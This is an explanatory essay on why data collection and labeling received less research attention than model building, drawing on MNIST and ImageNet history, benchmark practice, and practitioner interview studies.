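# Data collection and labeling in machine learning research: why they received less attention than models, and whether that is changing

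## What data work is, and what it means to say that research neglected it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. A programmer gives an algorithm many examples, such as photographs or sentences, and the algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The result is a model. Building one takes two kinds of labor. *Data work* means deciding what data a project needs, then collecting, labeling, checking, documenting and maintaining it. *Model work* means designing and training the algorithms that learn from the data.

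Since about 2020, many machine learning researchers have argued that their field rewarded model work and neglected data work. They often quote the line "everyone wants to do the model work". Whether they are right depends on what counts as data work and what counts as neglect.

### One project, from gearbox to test score

A workshop can rebuild a worn car gearbox instead of scrapping it, but someone first has to inspect every gear and decide whether it can be reused. Bauer, Geng and colleagues wanted a model to do this inspection (*A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, 2025).

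They first took apart two gearboxes, an automatic from a BMW and a six-speed manual from a Mini, cleaned the parts and chose 46 to photograph. All were nearly round, so each could turn on a 3D-printed axle in front of a camera. They took one picture of each side of every tooth, so a gear with 49 teeth gave 98 pictures, and then cut small square patches from the pictures. These choices limited what a model could learn about wear from the dataset, which has no truck gears and no parts photographed in bad light.

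Choosing the objects for a dataset can take longer than any other step. Factories produce few defective parts, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) damaged items on purpose for *Real-IAD Variety*. Their collection has 198,950 images of 160 kinds of object, and 12 people spent 11,000 hours choosing and obtaining the materials, or about 23 forty-hour weeks each.

The next step was labeling, also called annotation, which means attaching to each example the answer a model should learn or be scored against. Bauer and colleagues marked every patch "OK" or "not OK" by written criteria. Light scratches, a little pitting and cleaning stains passed, while larger pits, notches and corroded surfaces failed. The researchers discussed the borderline cases among themselves and ended up with 15,588 labeled patches, 7,254 of them not OK.

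They could have asked for more detailed labels. A labeler can draw a box around a crack or trace it pixel by pixel, which takes much longer. *Segmentation-Based Deep-Learning Approach for Surface-Defect Detection* (Tabernik, Šela and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of label on 399 photographs of an electrical component, 52 of which show a crack. The best model was trained on slightly thickened tracings and got one photograph wrong. The best model trained on rough tilted boxes got two wrong. The rougher labels did nearly as well, although a difference of one photograph is weak evidence with only 52 cracks.

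For *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of defects in civil infrastructure, several cheap, non-expert labelers first marked the same images independently. Their "recognition quality", a measure of how much they agreed on which defects were present, was 25 percent. A majority vote does not help when the labelers cannot recognize defects, so the project switched to an outside vendor working from long written guidelines and sent back batches with too many errors.

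Even the set of labels is a choice. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74 percent accuracy. The investigators then relabeled the same pixels with five broader types, and a new model reached 92 percent. The higher accuracy doesn't help someone who needs all 14 types to choose a landing site.

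Bauer and colleagues then checked their labels using models. They divided the patches into five parts, trained on four, predicted the labels of the fifth, and rechecked by hand wherever prediction and label disagreed. They corrected the labels and repeated the procedure, and the disagreements fell from 1,161 to 543, then 422, then 390. They also reviewed 635 patches for which the models' predictions were uncertain and changed 106 of those labels. The method is sensible, but it misses labeling mistakes when the model confidently predicts the same wrong label.

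They also threw out patches that showed nothing relevant, which is a small part of *curation*, the selecting, filtering, deduplicating and mixing of already collected data. *Data-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (Jakubik, Vössing and colleagues, 2022), named for a term that a 2021 campaign made popular, makes a similar distinction between refining the data a project has and extending it with new examples or labels. The match is not exact, because the paper counts correcting old labels as refinement. Curation needs computers and existing files, whereas collection and labeling need gearboxes, cameras and people who know what scuffing looks like. The difference matters when judging whether research neglected data work, because a field could put a lot of effort into curation while hardly anyone collected new data.

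Model work begins only at this point. The *training set* is the data a model learns from, and the *test set* is separate data on which researchers score it. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) gives the usual proportions as 50 to 70 percent for training and 15 to 30 percent for testing. The rest is the validation set, which researchers use to choose between versions of the model. They should use the test set once, at the end, because if they tune the model to it, the score no longer shows how well the model handles new data.

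A *benchmark* is a fixed test set with a scoring rule, which lets different groups compare their models. For defects the rule cannot be plain accuracy: if one part in a hundred is bad, a model that passes everything is 99 percent accurate. Bauer and colleagues used the F1 score. Precision (P) is the share of flagged parts that really are defective, recall (R) is the share of defective parts that the model flags, and

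F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

They tried several well-known architectures, or model designs. When they assigned patches to training and test sets at random, every fully trained model scored above 96 percent on average. When they tested the models on a category of part that was missing from the training set, the averages dropped to between 63 and 71 percent. The choice of architecture made little difference in either case. Some model work did help, since changing the training objective improved the results on unseen kinds of part.

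Data work continues after the scoring is done. Someone has to record how the photographs were collected, but people often skip this step. Carvalho and colleagues found that KolektorSDD2, a public defect dataset, came with no precise account of its collection conditions, or even of what the photographed objects are.

### The complaint, then and now

The claim that research neglected data work means that researchers gave it less attention than its importance justified. This claim predates the current generation of models. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, divided the process of getting knowledge out of databases into nine steps. Selecting and cleaning the data came early, and the seventh step was data mining, the search for patterns. They wrote that most previous work had focused on the seventh step, although success in practice depended on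 the others too.

*Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (Qiu, 2026) describes a "model-first" habit in which researchers take an available architecture, tune it on a public benchmark, and only afterwards ask what physical problem they have solved. Qiu does not blame them, because model experiments take few resources to run, leaderboards make rank visible, and short publication cycles favor quick results. Collecting new data takes more resources at the outset and may never improve results on an established benchmark.

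These complaints concern different kinds of work. Fayyad and colleagues assumed that a database already existed, so they mostly meant that curation was neglected. Qiu means going out with a sensor to measure something new. Both complaints rest on the impressions of experienced researchers, and Qiu acknowledges that the conversations behind part of the argument were informal and no substitute for a survey. Testing the claim requires deciding what to count as "attention", which can mean published papers, professional credit, money or working time.

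### Four kinds of attention

Papers are the easiest to count, and the claim about them is that researchers publish too little about data relative to models. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new real-world driving datasets, but that number means little without the number of papers on driving models for comparison.

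Professional credit covers citations, authorship, prizes and jobs, and the same driving papers show that publishing a dataset doesn't guarantee it. A few datasets received the great majority of the citations, while hundreds received few or none. Yoo and colleagues point out that citations are an imperfect sign of use. Still, the pattern could encourage as well as discourage someone who wants to build a career on making a dataset, because the makers of the few famous ones did very well.

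Money for data work might mean research grants, wages for labelers, or payment to the people whose writing a model learns from. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what that writing would cost. It assumes that a person writes 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words. At that rate, the text used to train 64 language models would have cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself, and developers got most of it for almost nothing. The wage and writing speed were chosen to keep the estimate low. However, the estimate is for rewriting all the text from scratch, and a developer might value the same text at much less.

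*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) discusses the organization Tattle's work on a safety benchmark. Tattle found that it had to convince grant funders before it could pay data workers better, and that this approach made funding for larger datasets less likely.

Measured by working time, data work does not seem neglected. Williams and Huang (1996), in *Modelling the KDD Process*, wrote that the stages other than mining took up to 95 percent of the effort, based on anecdote and their own experience. Whang, Roh and colleagues (2021), in *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning*, cite estimates that collecting and preparing data takes 45 percent of the time in a machine learning project, or even 80 to 90 percent. They also report a common industry complaint that research institutions put 90 percent of their effort into algorithms and 10 percent into data, although the time each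 takes suggests the opposite split. The complaint is not based on a measurement, but if it is roughly right, universities spend too little time on data while companies spend plenty, and a single answer for the whole field would hide that difference.

So the four claims can be true or false separately. A field could publish many dataset papers and promote nobody for writing them, or spend most of its hours on data and pay badly for those hours. Each claim also depends on how much attention data deserves, which is harder to measure than how much it gets. The improvement in a model when somebody improves its data is a better guide than the hours spent, since a task can be slow without mattering much. Whang and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding more examples with poor labels eventually stopped helping, and only better labels raised accuracy further. This result supports work on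 labeling where labels are bad, but it is weak evidence about projects whose labels are already good.

### Training data and test data

Each of the four measures can also give different results for training data and test data, because the two serve different purposes. According to *Data Excellence for AI* (Lease and Paritosh, 2022), training data defines what researchers want a model to learn, and test data is how they measure progress. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) accordingly treats making training sets and making evaluation sets as separate goals with separate methods.

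A company might spend heavily on new training examples but keep scoring its models on a test set that nobody has looked at for years. Researchers might also argue over every question in a benchmark while training models on text collected in bulk from the web that nobody has read. Spending on training data is therefore not evidence of care over test data.

Neglect of the test set is harder to notice than neglect of the training set, because a weak test set can produce a good score. Yoo and colleagues ran a recent driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, on two little-used datasets, one from Northern Europe in bad weather and one from India. The model misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. These are selected examples and not a failure rate, but standard benchmarks do not fully capture such errors. Högberg and colleagues cite a case from medical imaging in which undocumented processing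 steps had made an open collection of MRI data easier to work with than real scans. When researchers applied a model developed on that collection to newly collected scans, its performance dropped by 47 percent.

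## MNIST and ImageNet: who made the datasets and who got the credit

Credit is easiest to trace for famous datasets, because thousands of researchers used them and had to decide whom to cite. The usual examples are MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The people who collected the handwriting used in MNIST got very few citations for it, while the makers of ImageNet won prizes.

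### From handwriting forms to MNIST

In the early 1990s, Wilson, Garris and Wilkinson of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had people fill in forms by hand, then digitized them. About 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the characters for training, and 500 high school students wrote a harder set for testing. The full collection has 814,255 characters, almost half of them digits, according to *EMNIST* (2017).

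This split made it hard to compare algorithms. A low score on the students' digits could mean that a model had learned badly or that it had never seen a teenager's handwriting. Burges, Cortes and LeCun therefore put the digits of 250 students in a new training set and those of the other 250 in a new test set, then added census employees' digits until each set had 60,000. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centered it in an image of 28 by 28. They finished the new dataset, MNIST, in 1994. They released only 10,000 of the test digits, possibly because the computers of the time were slow, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

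The published account of this procedure was two paragraphs long. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) tried to recreate the dataset from it and could not, although Bottou had co-written it. It did not make clear how the makers had cropped the original scans, which stray pixels they had ignored, or how they had rounded the position of each digit's center. Following the recipe exactly produced one eight too few and one zero too many, which turned out to be a duplicate that the makers had removed. Yadav and Bottou found an unusual resampling method in some very old code, matched their digits against the MNIST digits, and revised their procedure several times.

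The reconstruction of MNIST revealed facts that its users had not known for 25 years. Half of the 10,000 test digits come from only 48 census employees, whose neat writing causes few errors. Unless researchers shuffle the training set, half of the digits that a model processes together may well come from one person. A rounding error also left the digits about half a pixel off center. NIST had recorded who wrote each digit, but MNIST did not include that information.

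In *DMLR*, an editorial about data-centric research, Oala, Maskey and colleagues (2023) compared citation counts from October 2023. The original NIST publications had fewer than 150 citations in total, while the paper that presented LeNet, a neural network for reading digits, had 60,000. The LeNet paper, which researchers often cite when they mean the MNIST dataset, did not cite the NIST publications.

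The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because LeNet was influential in its own right and many of those 60,000 citations have nothing to do with the digits. Some researchers also credit NIST through another document, as Yadav and Bottou do when they cite a 1995 guide to the database, and the count may leave such citations out. Still, if only one in a hundred citations of the LeNet paper referred to the data, those 600 would be at least four times as many as the NIST publications received. Citing the LeNet paper for MNIST also leaves out two of the three people who made the dataset, Cortes and Burges, who are not among the paper's four authors.

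The iris dataset is an older, similar case. Edgar Anderson, a botanist, spent much of the 1920s and 1930s measuring irises. Ronald Fisher published some of the measurements in a 1936 paper on a statistical method, and tens of thousands of researchers have since used them to test algorithms. *Datasets*, a chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan in a textbook on fairness in machine learning, points out that most of these researchers have no interest in irises. They use the measurements as a convenient source of real numbers, which helps to explain why few of them ask who collected them.

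### Building ImageNet

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and their colleagues wanted pictures for most of the nouns in English. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and arranges them in a tree, so that "car" and "automobile" share an entry and "chair" comes under "furniture".

To find pictures, the ImageNet team typed each entry's words into several image search engines. The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team varied the queries, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. For the dog breed "whippet", they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

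Search results contain many wrong pictures, so the ImageNet team paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Workers read the definition of a category and marked the pictures that matched it. Several workers judged each picture independently, and the team kept it only if a convincing majority said yes. To decide how many votes a category needed, the team had at least ten workers judge a first sample of its pictures and measured how much they agreed. A picture of a "Burmese cat" might need five votes, while a picture of a "cat" would need fewer.

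Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 pictures by hand and found only five mistakes. Other researchers have found more mistakes, which arose partly because the workers judged one proposed label at a time and, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, saw no alternatives. By August 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 categories, labeled by about 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

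ImageNet attracted only modest attention at first. The team presented it in 2009 as a poster at CVPR, the main computer vision conference, and Li has recalled that federal agencies turned down her grant applications for it. In 2010 the team started an annual contest using 1,000 of ImageNet's categories. PASCAL VOC, the earlier contest they based it on, had 20. Entrants trained models on about 1.2 million labeled pictures, ran them on test pictures whose labels the organizers kept secret, and sent the answers to a server for scoring.

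In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Models had five guesses for each test picture. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. A small part of this lead came from extra data. The team had combined the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, and without those two the error was 16.4 percent.

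The ImageNet contest drew money to neural networks. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) writes that industrial laboratories, and later almost the whole research world, put thousands of highly paid people and billions of dollars into them. He also argues that AlexNet's technology got attention because AlexNet happened to win, and that other designs could have produced the same improvement. Researchers demonstrated such designs only later, so his argument is about what might have happened.

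ImageNet also brought its creators recognition. In 2019 CVPR gave their 2009 paper its prize for lasting influence, and in 2025 Li shared the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with six others, including Hinton and LeCun. Oala and colleagues cite ImageNet and CIFAR, a smaller image dataset, as proof that data work is sometimes appreciated.

ImageNet's makers probably got more credit than NIST for several reasons. They gave the dataset its own name and paper and ran the contest themselves, so anyone who reported a score had a reason to cite them. NIST's handwriting samples reached most researchers only after other people had repackaged and renamed them. ImageNet also became widely famous only after a model did well on it, three years after the poster. ImageNet is an exception to the complaint that dataset makers get too little credit, but other dataset makers cannot count on the same luck.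 The credit also went to the people who designed the dataset, and hardly any went to individual workers among the 49,000.

### The common task method

ImageNet's contest was what the linguist Mark Liberman calls a common task. According to Donoho, a common task has a shared public dataset, a fixed scoring method, competitors, and a public leaderboard.

Researchers had shared data informally since the 1950s, but the practice became formal in the 1980s, when funders distrusted artificial intelligence because its researchers had promised too much. Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, proposed stricter evaluation as a way to get funding again. He asked NIST to make shared speech datasets and judged his program by how well systems recognized the speech in them. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church's recollection that researchers first objected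 to two tests a year and later tested themselves every hour.

DARPA's money, often paid to NIST, covered collecting and curating the data as well as running the contests, so the contest method does not by itself leave data work underfunded. But somebody has to do most of the data work before a contest starts, and the competitors get credit for what they do afterwards.

### Why a better model is easy to prove and better data is not

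A researcher who wants to show that her new digit-reading model beats an old one can train both on the same MNIST training digits and test them on the same 10,000 test digits. Since the data is identical, any real difference in the scores must come from the models and how she trained them. Because she did not choose the digits, nobody can accuse her of picking easy ones.

The shared test digits also allow her to prove a very small gain. Yadav and Bottou give the statistics. An error rate of 1 percent on 10,000 digits means 100 mistakes, with a margin of about 20 either way, so two models would have to differ by about 40 mistakes before their margins stopped overlapping. But when both models read the same digits, she can ignore every digit that both get right or both get wrong. Let *a* be the number of digits that only the old model misreads and *b* the number that only the new model misreads.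 She can be 95 percent confident that the new model is better if

a − b ≥ 1.7 √(a + b).

If *a* is 4 and *b* is 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 3.4, so four digits out of 10,000 are enough.

This advantage lasts even when many people use the same test set. In Yadav and Bottou's example, the old model makes 200 mistakes and the new one 170, with *a* = 40 and *b* = 10. The conclusion that the new model is better would hold even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. The ordinary margin around the old model's error rate would be too wide to tell the two apart after only 50 experiments. The researcher needs no new data, and she needs little time if the old model's code is public. Donoho describes her whole contribution as one number that others can reproduce.

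Suppose she improves the training data instead, by collecting digits from people whose handwriting MNIST lacks. Her score may not rise, because the test set lacks their handwriting too. If it does rise, she cannot compare it fairly with published scores from models trained on the old digits. She has to retrain those models on her new data to show how much the data contributed.

Correcting the training data can lower a model's test score. Yadav and Bottou found that training on properly centered digits gave substantially worse results on the official MNIST test digits, which are still half a pixel off center. The centering error probably does little harm in itself, since the training and test digits only need to match. But fixing a more serious fault in the training data could also lower the score if the test data still had that fault.

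Researchers do not move up a leaderboard by making a better test set. Recht and colleagues made a new one for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on it, by about as much as the field had gained in five years. The models stayed in nearly the same order, but the experiment taught researchers a lot about how far to trust the scores.

Benchmark results hide the largest gains from data because all entrants share them. Everyone in the 2012 ImageNet competition could train on the same 1.2 million pictures, so AlexNet's lead over the runner-up doesn't show how much those pictures helped. Comparing results across datasets gives a better idea. On handwritten digits in the 1990s, neural networks did no better than support vector machines, which *Datasets* names as one reason why interest in neural networks declined. On ImageNet, neural networks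 were clearly better. The new dataset changed researchers' minds about which kind of model to use, but leaderboards rank only models.

Some gains from data appear on leaderboards as features of a model. LeCun kept a list of MNIST results on a personal website, and in the 1999 version a small neural network had an error rate of 4.7 percent. The same network had an error rate of 3.6 percent when it was also trained on distorted digits, and the list noted the extra examples in brackets after the network's name.

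### Arguments for and against the method

The main defense of the common task method is that it made research fast. Donoho thinks that rapid progress needs shared data, shared code and public contests together. With all three, a researcher can rerun someone else's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and see whether the score improves. Contestants for the million-dollar Netflix prize had data and a leaderboard but did not have to share their code, so others could not easily build on their work.

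Donoho's best evidence is that face, fingerprint, voice and text recognition improved steadily in contests before neural networks became dominant. A contest in predicting protein shapes has run since 1994. This history makes it hard to give neural networks all the credit, but it does not prove that contests caused the rapid progress, since people may have set them up mainly for problems where a single score made sense. Donoho also gives data work more credit than it receives in citations. He puts shared data first in his list of ingredients and praises Jonathon Phillips of NIST, among others, for collecting data and organizing contests.

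*Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) proposes similar contests for science and engineering, with a growing collection of datasets about physical systems that change over time.

Sharing test sets on the internet breaks the rule that researchers should use a test set only once, since popular ones attract tens of thousands of evaluations. Yet the damage seems small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), by Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues, notes that newer models also did better on newly made test sets, although the newer models' developers had had more time to adapt to the old ones.

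Yadav and Bottou could check this more strictly than most researchers because they had recovered the 50,000 lost digits, which came from the same source as the official ones. A version of LeNet misread 0.82 percent of the official test digits and 1.08 percent of the lost ones, so the official score was too optimistic. But the models ranked almost the same on both sets, and the same model came first. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, say that today's best models misread only a few pathological digits, so MNIST stopped being useful mainly because it became too easy.

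In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including bias and the exploitation of labelers. He argues that benchmarks worked anyway, because the ranking of models on one image dataset largely holds on others, even when the scores do not. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He is less confident about language models, which train on huge amounts of web text. A model may have been trained on something like the test questions, in which case its rank partly reflects what it memorized.

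This defense also helps to explain the neglect of data work. In theory, the best way to test a new model is to collect fresh data for it, which is slow and expensive. Shared test sets let most researchers skip that step, and much of the speed came from this. One team did the data work and thousands of others worked on models. That was efficient as long as the one team had done it well and another team was willing to build the next dataset.

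Critics doubt that the labeling was done well enough. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of problems with datasets in computer vision and language processing, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) write that as the field turned to very large datasets, researchers came to dismiss skilled annotation as slow and expensive. Researchers took data from the web, hired untrained crowd workers, and treated the labels as facts, although labeling involves interpretation. This hid both the judgments behind a dataset and the people who made them.

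A high score on a dataset can mean very little. Paullada and colleagues describe reading comprehension tests on which models did well even after researchers removed part of the input that a person would need to do better than guess. The models had relied on accidental patterns in how people wrote the questions and answers. Paullada and colleagues also describe a dataset on diabetes among the Akimel O'odham people of Arizona. Researchers have used it thousands of times to test algorithms, mostly for work unrelated to diabetes, while taking part in medical research did not significantly reduce obesity or diabetes in the community.

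Hardt's evidence about rankings shows that reusing a test set does little harm when the task makes sense, but it does not answer this criticism. Two reading tests with the same flaw may rank models in the same order without measuring reading at all. The critics have not shown that the field would have advanced as quickly without fixed benchmarks, and ImageNet is strong evidence that a flawed dataset can still be very useful. Orr and Kang (2024) write that it is now almost impossible to think of a recognized machine learning task apart from its benchmark, which makes an alternative hard to test.

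Paullada and colleagues want people to make datasets carefully, with experts from the relevant field and with respect for those who supply the data. They accept that such datasets would cost more and be smaller than the famous ones. They also warn that repairing individual datasets won't help much while researchers define progress mainly as a better score on a dataset. For the same reason, a researcher who spends years on a small, careful dataset usually gets credit only after others adopt it and report scores on it, and a dataset for one narrow purpose will probably attract fewer users than a general one like ImageNet.

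## Interviews with 53 practitioners: the data cascades study

For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and four colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who built AI systems to learn how people on ordinary projects treat their data. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each. The title is a remark by one of the interviewees, who worked on healthcare in India.

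Of the 53 practitioners, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the US and 14 in East and West Africa. Startups employed 28 of them, large companies 16 and universities 9. All worked on what the researchers call high-stakes uses, such as detecting cancer or landslides and deciding on loans, where a wrong answer can hurt someone. The researchers found them through developer groups, mailing lists, personal contacts and earlier interviewees. Two of the researchers then read the interview notes several times and sorted the practitioners' experiences into categories.

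### Data cascades and what set them off

The researchers used the term *data cascade* for a chain of later failures that starts with a problem in the data. For example, models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use when the images had small specks of dust.

Forty-nine of the 53 practitioners (92 percent) described at least one cascade, and 24 (45.3 percent) described two or more. Sambasivan and colleagues traced the cascades to four causes, and some practitioners had encountered several.

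| Cause of the cascade | All (53) | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | US (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The physical world was messier than the training data, or changed | 54.7% | 56.5% | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Developers lacked expertise in the subject | 43.4% | 47.8% | 57.1% | 25% |
| Developers and data collectors had conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 30.4% | 57.1% | 12.5% |
| Organizations documented data poorly | 20.8% | 17.4% | 35.7% | 12.5% |

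Cascades caused by physical conditions took the longest to appear, sometimes two to three years. On a road safety project in India, the slightest camera movement could stop the system from detecting traffic violations.

Conflicting rewards arose because nurses, farmers and patrollers often collected the data on top of their normal jobs. A community health worker in India told a startup founder that the pay stayed at 3,000 rupees a month no matter how good the data was. A robotics developer in the US described losing four months of medical data to poor documentation, because collaborators had changed its format and left out details. By contrast, an ocean research team kept field notes so thorough that they included the time of a lunch break, and that note later helped the team save a large part of its dataset.

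The regional differences are based on very few people. Conflicting rewards affected eight of the 14 people in Africa and two of the 16 in the US. Differences in access to existing data could plausibly explain the gap. Across the sample, 74 percent had to collect data from scratch, usually with local partners. Most people in India and Africa had to do this, while those in the US could mostly start from satellite images, sensors and public datasets.

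### How the poaching predictions failed

A wildlife project in India shows how a cascade develops. The team built a model to predict where poachers would strike, so that patrollers could go there first. But most poaching attacks were missing from its data. A model trained on such data learns where people have recorded poaching, which may not be where most of it happens.

The usual test would not reveal this problem, because a test set taken from the same records has the same gaps. Sambasivan and colleagues use poaching to illustrate that a model can score highly even when its data doesn't accurately represent the world.

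The team discovered the gap only after deploying the model, when patrollers objected that the predicted places were wrong. There were already too few patrollers, so following the model could have meant guarding some areas too heavily while poachers moved to others. The researchers report this as a risk and do not say that it happened.

Wildlife developers then had to go back for information missing from their datasets, such as whether a person in the area was a villager, a wildlife worker or a poacher, and where the water sources were. Asking the patrollers before training the models would probably have been much cheaper.

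Asking an expert does not fix every gap of this kind. A product owner interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) described studying car crashes with data that the cars recorded. Because the worst crashes destroy the recording hardware, a team could examine 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important tenth, which the product owner said accounted for 95 percent of fatal accidents. Handling the recordings more carefully would not help, because data on the missing crashes has to come from another source.

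### Why people put the model first

The practitioners Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed already believed that data mattered, so ignorance does not explain its neglect. They gave reasons related to careers, training and money.

Work on models led to publications and then citations, which helped people get jobs and research residencies. Improvements to data were harder to track, as they are on leaderboards, and were seldom rewarded.

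In their courses, students practiced on small, clean datasets, and teachers seldom covered how to plan data collection, train labelers or document the result. A computer science professor in the US said that people in the field never get training in data collection. Most of the American practitioners had specialized in AI in graduate school, while most of those in India and Africa had taught themselves after a computer science degree, but both routes provided little training in data work.

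Some of this knowledge may be hard to teach. For *The Grind for Good Data*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 practitioners who had built datasets and divided their work into six steps and 14 tasks. The practitioners said that textbook methods were not enough and that they had learned what to fix by looking through a lot of data. They also had to make compromises that depended on the project. One used fewer label types so that labelers could work faster, although the simpler labels described the data less well. There was no agreed measure of data quality to settle such choices.

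Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that clients and funders were reluctant to pay for good data collection and labeling, especially in India and Africa. Clients expected "magic" from AI and cared about the model's performance, so some developers tuned their models to look good in demonstrations.

These are the interviewees' own explanations, and the researchers did not check them against hiring decisions or budgets. The career explanation fits universities and research laboratories better than a startup selling crop software, where clients' reluctance probably matters more. The researchers recommended that employers count data work in promotions and that conferences accept more research on data. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, opened a track for dataset papers in 2021, and its organizers cited the study.

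### How far to trust the 92 percent

The 92 percent figure counts people rather than projects, so someone who had seen one project in ten go wrong because of data would be included. The definition of a data cascade also covers everything from wasted time to harm to patients. The interviewers asked specifically about data quality and its effects, which makes people more likely to remember such problems.

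The researchers did not interview a comparison group of people working on ordinary consumer products, and they did not count failures that started with a bad model or a badly chosen goal. The study therefore cannot show that data is the most common cause of failure. For *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners in 25 countries in early 2022 and let them write down whatever they thought made projects fail. Common answers included poor data quality, poor understanding of the problem, and customers who expected too much.

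The percentages also depend on how the researchers sorted the interviews. They did not measure whether two people sorting independently would agree, because they saw the categories as a step in their thinking rather than a result. That is reasonable for finding themes, but a figure such as 43.4 percent is less exact than it looks.

Sambasivan and colleagues have stronger evidence about how cascades happen, because many interviewees could say what went wrong and when they noticed. They also report that the teams with the fewest cascades worked closely with subject experts, kept clear documentation and checked incoming data regularly. This suggests that these practices help prevent cascades, although those teams may also have had more money and time.

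The study is mainly about practice. Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked at universities, and all nine were building systems for real use. It is good evidence that developers undervalue data work, but it does not measure what researchers publish.

### What industry teams wanted from research

An earlier study, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), did compare practice with research on fairness. The researchers interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten companies and then surveyed 267 practitioners to learn what teams do when a product works worse for some groups of people than for others.

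Fairness researchers had mostly treated the training data as fixed and invented algorithms to reduce the bias it caused. Most interviewees said their teams looked to the data first. One team found that its image captioning system often described female doctors as nurses, and traced the error to imbalances in its training data. In the survey, 65 percent said their teams had some control over data collection. Among the 21 percent whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73 percent had collected more training data, the most common remedy.

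Collecting more data was sometimes difficult in ways that an algorithm would not fix. A developer of a captioning system knew that it misidentified celebrities from some countries, but could not pick out correct pictures of Taiwanese celebrities because nobody on the team knew what they all looked like. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, but could not tell which schools to collect them from without paying to have every essay scored.

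This is stronger evidence than the cascades study provides that researchers and practitioners attended to different things. However, the 73 percent comes from only about 56 people, and the researchers deliberately approached teams whose products had been in the news for bias. It also concerns only one branch of research. The practitioners were not models of careful data work either, since most said that their teams had no process for collecting balanced data.

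### Does data work take 80 percent of the time?

Many writers say that data scientists spend 80 percent of their time preparing data. *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), a paper about using language models for this work, still gives that figure as an upper limit. If it were typical, data scientists would be spending most of their time on work that gets little credit.

Leigh Dodds (2020), in *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data*, looked for the source of the 80% figure. An IBM marketing page cited a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* blog post, which cited a 2017 IBM blog post, which cited a 2016 survey by CrowdFlower, a company that sold data labeling and cleaning.

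A chart in CrowdFlower's *2016 Data Scientist report* of what data scientists "spend the most time doing" has 60 percent for cleaning and organizing data and 19 percent for collecting it. According to the text beside the chart, three out of five data scientists spend the most time on cleaning, so the chart seems to count people, not hours. If 100 data scientists each spent 30 percent of the week cleaning data and less on any other task, such a chart would show 100 percent for cleaning.

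*The central role of data quality*, a textbook chapter by Martin Shepperd, calls the wording ambiguous and points out that CrowdFlower did not describe its sample. According to a *Forbes* article that Guess quotes in *Survey Shows Data Scientists Spend Most of Their Time Cleaning Data*, CrowdFlower surveyed about 80 people. The *Forbes* article restated the result as 80 percent of the work, and that version spread.

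The claim is older than the survey. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported, based on interviews and expert estimates, that data scientists spend 50 to 80 percent of their time collecting and preparing data. *Dirty Data in the Newsroom* (2025) cites a figure of 80 percent, but for the time and cost of data warehousing projects, which build large company databases and need not involve machine learning.

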